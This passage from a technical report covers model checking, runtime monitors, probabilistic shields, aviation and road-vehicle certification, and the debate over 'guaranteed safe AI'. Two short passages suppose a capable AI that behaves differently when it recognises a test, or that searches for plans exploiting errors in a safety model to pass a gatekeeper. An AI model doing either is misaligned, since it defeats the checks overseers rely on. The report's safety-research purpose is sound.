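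A proof may need only one of its assumptions to hold, as with two redundant sensors. If the sensors fail independently with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. But if the more reliable sensor fails only when the other one does, that probability is 0.9. The right formula therefore depends on how the proof combines its assumptions and on what causes the violations.

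Ruchkin and colleagues also tested formulas fitted to joint records of the monitors and the assumptions. One is logistic regression, which gives each monitor a weight. Another uses Bayes' rule to update the confidence at every step.

The test systems were a simulated hill-climbing car (2,002 runs) and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and sometimes has a stuck fin (194 runs). In each, one monitor estimated whether the system's state and sensor errors were within a verified region, and the other checked whether recent readings were consistent with the model's equations.

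The ranking score in the table is the probability that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

| Method | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking score | Vehicle: calibration error |
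|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Equation monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination ranked the outcomes better than either monitor alone. The product was among the better methods even though it needs no joint data. A violated assumption was also a useful warning, since only 18 per cent of the cases with a violation were safe for the car and 6 per cent for the vehicle.

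Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the calibration error for safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The term e₁ bounds how often a run is safe even though the model does not include it, e₂ bounds how often a run is safe even though the assumptions do not hold, and e₃ is the combined monitor's calibration error for the assumptions. The bound is therefore weaker when the model omits many safe runs or the assumptions are stricter than necessary.

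The average error can hide dangerous overconfidence. In its worst range of outputs, the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed this error for the vehicle but barely changed it for the car, where one monitor became less cautious at high confidence.

### Shields

A shield intervenes in individual decisions by blocking or replacing actions that an MDP shows to be too dangerous. It first computes the lowest possible failure probability V(s) from each state. The risk of an action a is then

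Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

the failure probability if the system takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. In the second cell of the corridor, driving slowly has a risk of 0.01 and driving fast 0.1. In the first cell, the risks are 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

Suppose the robot's probability of crashing must not exceed 0.15. A simple shield that blocks every action with a risk above 0.15 would allow fast driving in both cells, but a robot that always drove fast would crash with probability 0.19. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that common probabilistic shields share this weakness, because they assess each action separately and ignore the risks already taken.

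This problem does not arise when the requirement is that no failure ever happens. A classical shield permits only actions with the lowest possible risk. When that risk is zero, the shield guarantees safety and never interferes with a safe policy.

For other limits, a shield can track a risk budget. The robot starts with a budget of 0.15. If it drives fast in the first cell, the budget v for the second cell must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9v ≤ 0.15, so v is at most 0.056 and the shield blocks fast driving there. If it drives slowly first, v can be as high as 0.141, and the shield allows fast driving in the second cell.

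#### No shield can allow every safe policy

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that observes only the current run cannot always keep the probability of failure within a limit while allowing every safe policy. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and in each room it can choose a harmless action or one that always causes a crash. If the crash probability may be at most 0.5, a safe policy can choose the crash in either room, but not in both. When the robot is in one room, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in the other. If the shield allows the crash in both rooms, a policy that chooses it in both will exceed the limit. If it blocks the crash in one room, it interferes with a safe policy that crashes only there.

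Heck and colleagues build shields that fix a set of permitted choices. They add choices from recorded runs one at a time and keep each only if the worst permitted policy stays within a limit on the failure probability. The table shows results for a delivery drone whose policy does not account for safety, with the limit set to 0.2.

| Shield | Failure probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
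| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Classical | 0.000 | 21% |
| Common probabilistic shield | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from recorded runs | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built during operation | 0.160 | 54% |

In a model of a battery-powered device, the common probabilistic shield made no difference and allowed a failure probability of 0.479, when the limit was 0.01. The version of the shield built during operation must wait until the end of a run before it permits new choices, because updating at every step can make the resulting policy unsafe.

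Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by requiring the policy to divide its risk budget in advance. In the two-room example, the policy might assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages to 0.5. Their method builds on shields like the one in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which guarantees that the limit holds during and after training if the relevant probabilities are known.

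A sound shield's guarantee holds for any policy, so retraining the network does not require a new safety proof. But the shield needs the true current state, and a perception error can make it allow an unsafe action.

#### When the shield's model is wrong

On the wet floor, the budget shield would still allow the robot to drive slowly and then fast. The crash probability would be 0.208, above the limit of 0.15. Verifying a network and then shielding it with the same model are therefore not independent protections, because one wrong number in the model can invalidate both.

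Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested what happens when a program estimates the model from samples. With small and moderate samples, shields that used the most likely probabilities often missed the required safety level. Shields that used intervals and assumed the worst case met it but earned less reward, and with too few samples the program could not build them. Each evaluation used only 15 runs with each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 runs avoided failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability would be about 6 per cent, so the main support for these shields is the proof.

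*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that start with a list of possible transitions and periodically update intervals for their probabilities during training. The shield normally limits the risk over the next 100 steps to 5 per cent, but if no action meets the limit, it allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe. To collect data, the training program also takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the shield would allow it, so training itself has no safety guarantee.

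The shield's horizon, or how many steps ahead it calculates, can greatly affect both safety and reward. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of runs when the horizon was 75 steps or fewer, and in none when it was 100 or more. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

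In an aircraft collision task, the final policy was unsafe in about 8.3 per cent of runs, despite the 5 per cent limit. More frequent updates made the result worse, with 12.9 per cent of runs unsafe when updates came every 250 training runs and 7.0 per cent when they came every 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent gathers the most data on the first tolerable route it finds. The extra data narrows the intervals for that route, which makes it look safer than unexplored ones, and the shield then keeps the agent on it even if a safer route exists.

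## How model-checking results are used in safety cases and certification

An authority needs more than a model checker's result before it can approve an aircraft or a car. Engineers combine the result with other evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case starts from a top-level claim, such as "the aircraft stays on the runway after landing". Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a proof, a test report or an expert review to support it directly.

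### An assurance case for runway guidance

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) worked through an example for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, much as TaxiNet does. A flight management system combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assume design assurance level A, the strictest on a scale from A to E.

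The argument by Paul and colleagues has to establish three properties. "Intent" means that the written requirements capture what the system's users and owners want. "Correctness" means that the system meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions. "Innocuity" means that anything in the system that the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm. In conventional software, an engineer can trace each part of the code to a requirement and look for parts that have none. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements this way, so Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could fail and require a safeguard against each, either in the component itself or in the modules that use its output.

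They leave open what kind of evidence should support each claim. For a system like theirs, the work might divide up like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards includes every serious one | Hazard assessment, review by pilots and engineers | Engineering judgement |
| If the networks' error rates stay within set limits, the aircraft leaves the runway with at most the permitted probability | Probabilistic model of networks, controller and aircraft | Model checking |
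| The error rates do stay within those limits | Labelled images that the developers never used | Test data |
| Those images represent the conditions of use | Comparison with the intended airports, weather and light | Engineering judgement |
| The aircraft responds to steering as the model predicts | Runway trials | Test data |
| The flight management system raises an alarm when the estimates conflict | Model of its decision logic | Model checking |
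| The pilot or a backup system can take over in time | Simulator trials | Test data and judgement |
| The installed network behaves like the one the engineers tested | Comparison on the aircraft's own computer | Test data, sometimes formal proof |

The model checker supports two of the eight claims, and the first is conditional. Suppose it proves that the failure probability is at most 0.001 if the error rates stay within their limits, and the engineers are 95 per cent sure that they do. If the limits are wrong, the proven bound no longer applies, so the overall failure probability could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.051. Proving a bound lower than 0.001 would hardly reduce that figure, because 0.05 of it comes from doubt about the limits.

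Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures to have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. No set of test images could justify that much confidence in every premise. The standards for conventional airborne software avoid a similar problem by not assigning software a failure probability, and instead require more rigorous development and checking when the consequences of an error are worse. The top level of the safety case also still depends on judgement. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete, and they do not present their own as exhaustive.

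### How an assumption becomes a supplier's requirement

Different companies often build the modules of an aircraft or a car. The company that assembles the modules can use an assume-guarantee proof to determine what to require from each supplier.

In the example of the controller and the device, the combined system avoids failure with probability at least 0.995 if the controller warns first with probability at least 0.95. The 0.95 requirement can be written directly into the controller supplier's contract. The supplier could support it at 95 per cent confidence with 59 independent trials in which the controller always warns first, and needs no access to the device's design.

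If the supplier can guarantee only 0.93, the proven bound for the system drops to 0.993. The company can then ask the device's supplier to reduce the probability that an unwarned device fails from 0.1 to 0.07. This would bring the system's failure probability down to 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, which is within the limit.

For a perception network, such a requirement has to specify the conditions as well as the error rate. An error limit of 1 per cent of images means little unless the contract also defines the light, weather and airports. The requirement should also limit how long errors last, since a run of wrong estimates can be much more dangerous than isolated ones. It should focus on errors that affect the controller's commands. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that several wrong estimates from TaxiNet still lead to the right steering command, so requiring perfect estimates would be stricter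 than necessary.

Paul and colleagues place requirements on the modules on either side of their network. The camera units must crop and shrink images in exactly the same way during training, testing and flight. On the other side, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

A model checker could test whether an alarm within ten cycles is soon enough. At one cycle per second, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would cover about 310 metres in ten cycles, so the alarm might come too late. At twenty cycles per second, it would cover only about 15 metres.

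The rule also gives no protection if all three networks make the same mistake, because it only compares them with each other. Paul and colleagues used a network trained on images from all lighting conditions, but its squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, the afternoon and under cloud. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, so a model that treats the networks' errors as independent would make the system look safer than it is. The assurance case would need another safeguard for night landings or have to exclude them.

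### Aviation standards and regulators

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, lets a manufacturer replace some tests and reviews with formal methods, including model checking. The manufacturer has to show that the method never reports a false property as true, and justify the assumptions behind the analysis. Some tests on the real hardware remain necessary. Collins Aerospace (2019), an avionics manufacturer, said that formal methods could eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

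DO-333 suits the conventional software around a learned controller, such as the logic that compares the three estimates. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This suggests that verifying such code could take much less effort.

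The network itself fits the older standards badly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the example of test coverage. Engineers normally measure how much of a program their tests have run, and treat code the tests missed as a warning sign. In a neural network, every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

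#### Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design that existing rules do not cover.

EASA's guidance gives formal methods a limited role. Engineers usually convert a trained network to run on an aircraft's computer, and the conversion could change its behaviour. EASA expects that manufacturers will need specific verification methods, such as formal methods, to show that the converted network keeps its required properties. The guidance also mentions formal methods as an alternative to repeating the original tests on the converted network.

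EASA and Collins Aerospace studied other uses in a joint project that ended in 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes their work with a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. They showed that formal methods can help check data quality, the network's stability under small input changes, and whether it behaves as intended. These checks cover single outputs and don't require a model of how the aircraft moves. EASA and Collins also concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

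EASA (2026) published a draft of Issue 3 in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training used for many of the policies that researchers have model-checked. Binding rules are also in progress. According to a paper EASA presented in September 2026, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act, and they were still a proposal when the paper was written.

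#### The United States and the joint standard

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. When existing rules do not cover a design, the agency and the manufacturer agree on what evidence is needed and record the agreement in an "issue paper". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs.

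SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned components in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds steps for managing data and training to the usual development process. The first version covers only assurance levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two most critical levels, A and B. The FAA has objected that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished network.

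EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but an undated EUROCAE page gives a target of 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the committee met the June date.

### Road vehicles

The road-vehicle standards rely more explicitly on assurance cases. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, was first published in 2020, and its third edition followed in 2023. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but lets the manufacturer choose the methods. It also requires measurements during operation that could show that a claim in the case is false.

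ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It calls for an argument, with evidence, that the AI component meets its safety requirements. It builds on two existing standards, one for faults in a car's electronics and one for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but does not perform well enough. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

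Both documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them. Neither requires model checking, though a manufacturer could include the results as evidence. An assessor would then have to judge the model as well as the result.

### Has an authority accepted such a result?

There appears to be no public case of a manufacturer submitting a model-checking result for a system with a learned component to an authority, or of an authority accepting one. Certification files are mostly confidential, so unpublished cases may exist.

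The closest documented case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it as a trial because the pilot makes the final decision, which puts the network at level D. The company described the network, its permitted operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not mention model checking as part of the evidence.

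Collins has also developed formal checks for networks of this general kind. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method that divides the network's input space into regions and tries to prove that the error in each stays below a threshold. Where a proof fails, the method generates more data and divides the region further. It suits networks that have few inputs and approximate a known function, because the correct output is then available everywhere. Clavière reports a successful test on an avionics function but does not name the function or report any regulatory approval. The method checks the network in isolation from the aircraft.

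Current policy gives manufacturers little reason to use model checking on learned components. Model checking is most likely to be worth the effort when a failure would be catastrophic, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned components only below levels A and B. For a level D adviser with a pilot in charge, ordinary tests may be enough. The runway system of Paul and colleagues would be a much better candidate for model checking, but it is a research example and does not represent FAA policy.

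### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from aircraft modules to the most powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification. These correspond to the model, the requirement and the model checker in earlier sections, but the system under study could be a country's electricity grid or a large part of its economy.

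The strongest argument for the proposal is that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out in untried situations. A capable AI might also behave differently if it recognises a test. A proof covers everything the model allows. The AI can write the proof itself, because a small, trusted program can check it. People then don't have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof.

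Critics accept the logic but doubt that anyone can supply an accurate enough model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, which only ever approximate the physical world. To prove that a new molecule won't harm people, for instance, researchers would need a far better model of the human body than they have. Specifying the property is just as difficult, because "harm" has no agreed mathematical definition.

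A capable AI could also make errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose it proposes 1,000 plans, each with a real 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the model rates 999 as unsafe but mistakenly rates one as safe. A gatekeeper that relies on the model would approve that one. An AI that searches hard for plans that pass the check will tend to find such mistakes, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

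Supporters reply that a model need not be exact as long as it allows for everything that might really happen. Engineers already do this with intervals and worst-case assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes models that represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Ammann also suggests limiting the chance of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing, so that nobody has to define a perfectly safe world. During operation, a monitor would compare observations with the model, and a backup controller could take over if they diverged. People would still have to examine the specification and assumptions, but these are much shorter than the proof. Supporters can add that every other safety method also depends on assumptions, many of which nobody writes down.

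Model-checking results work best for systems that engineers already know how to model, such as a power grid, which has measurable voltages, known equations and clear limits. An AI that advises millions of people affects the world mainly through how people respond, and checking its advice against every possible response might rule out almost all of it. The 2021 collision-avoidance study had a small version of this problem, when coarse cells gave a failure bound of 1.0 for networks that were much safer. Finer cells solved it because the equations of flight were known, but no comparable equations exist for human society.

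Critics therefore have the stronger case against a guarantee for general-purpose AI, but supporters have good evidence that guarantees can work in narrower uses. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. That result concerned software security, which did not require modelling everything the helicopter might encounter.

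#### What became of Safeguarded AI

The best-funded attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), first directed by Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build international support for deploying powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes.

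In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a separate part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than open access through a chat service, but developers had already made high-risk AI widely available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its main applications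 are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so they do not settle whether an adequate model of the world is possible. They move the work to an area where the critics' objection is weaker, because a program's code is available in full and a proof can refer to it directly. The proofs still depend on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend its methods to energy, transport and medical devices, where the proofs would again depend on models of the physical world.
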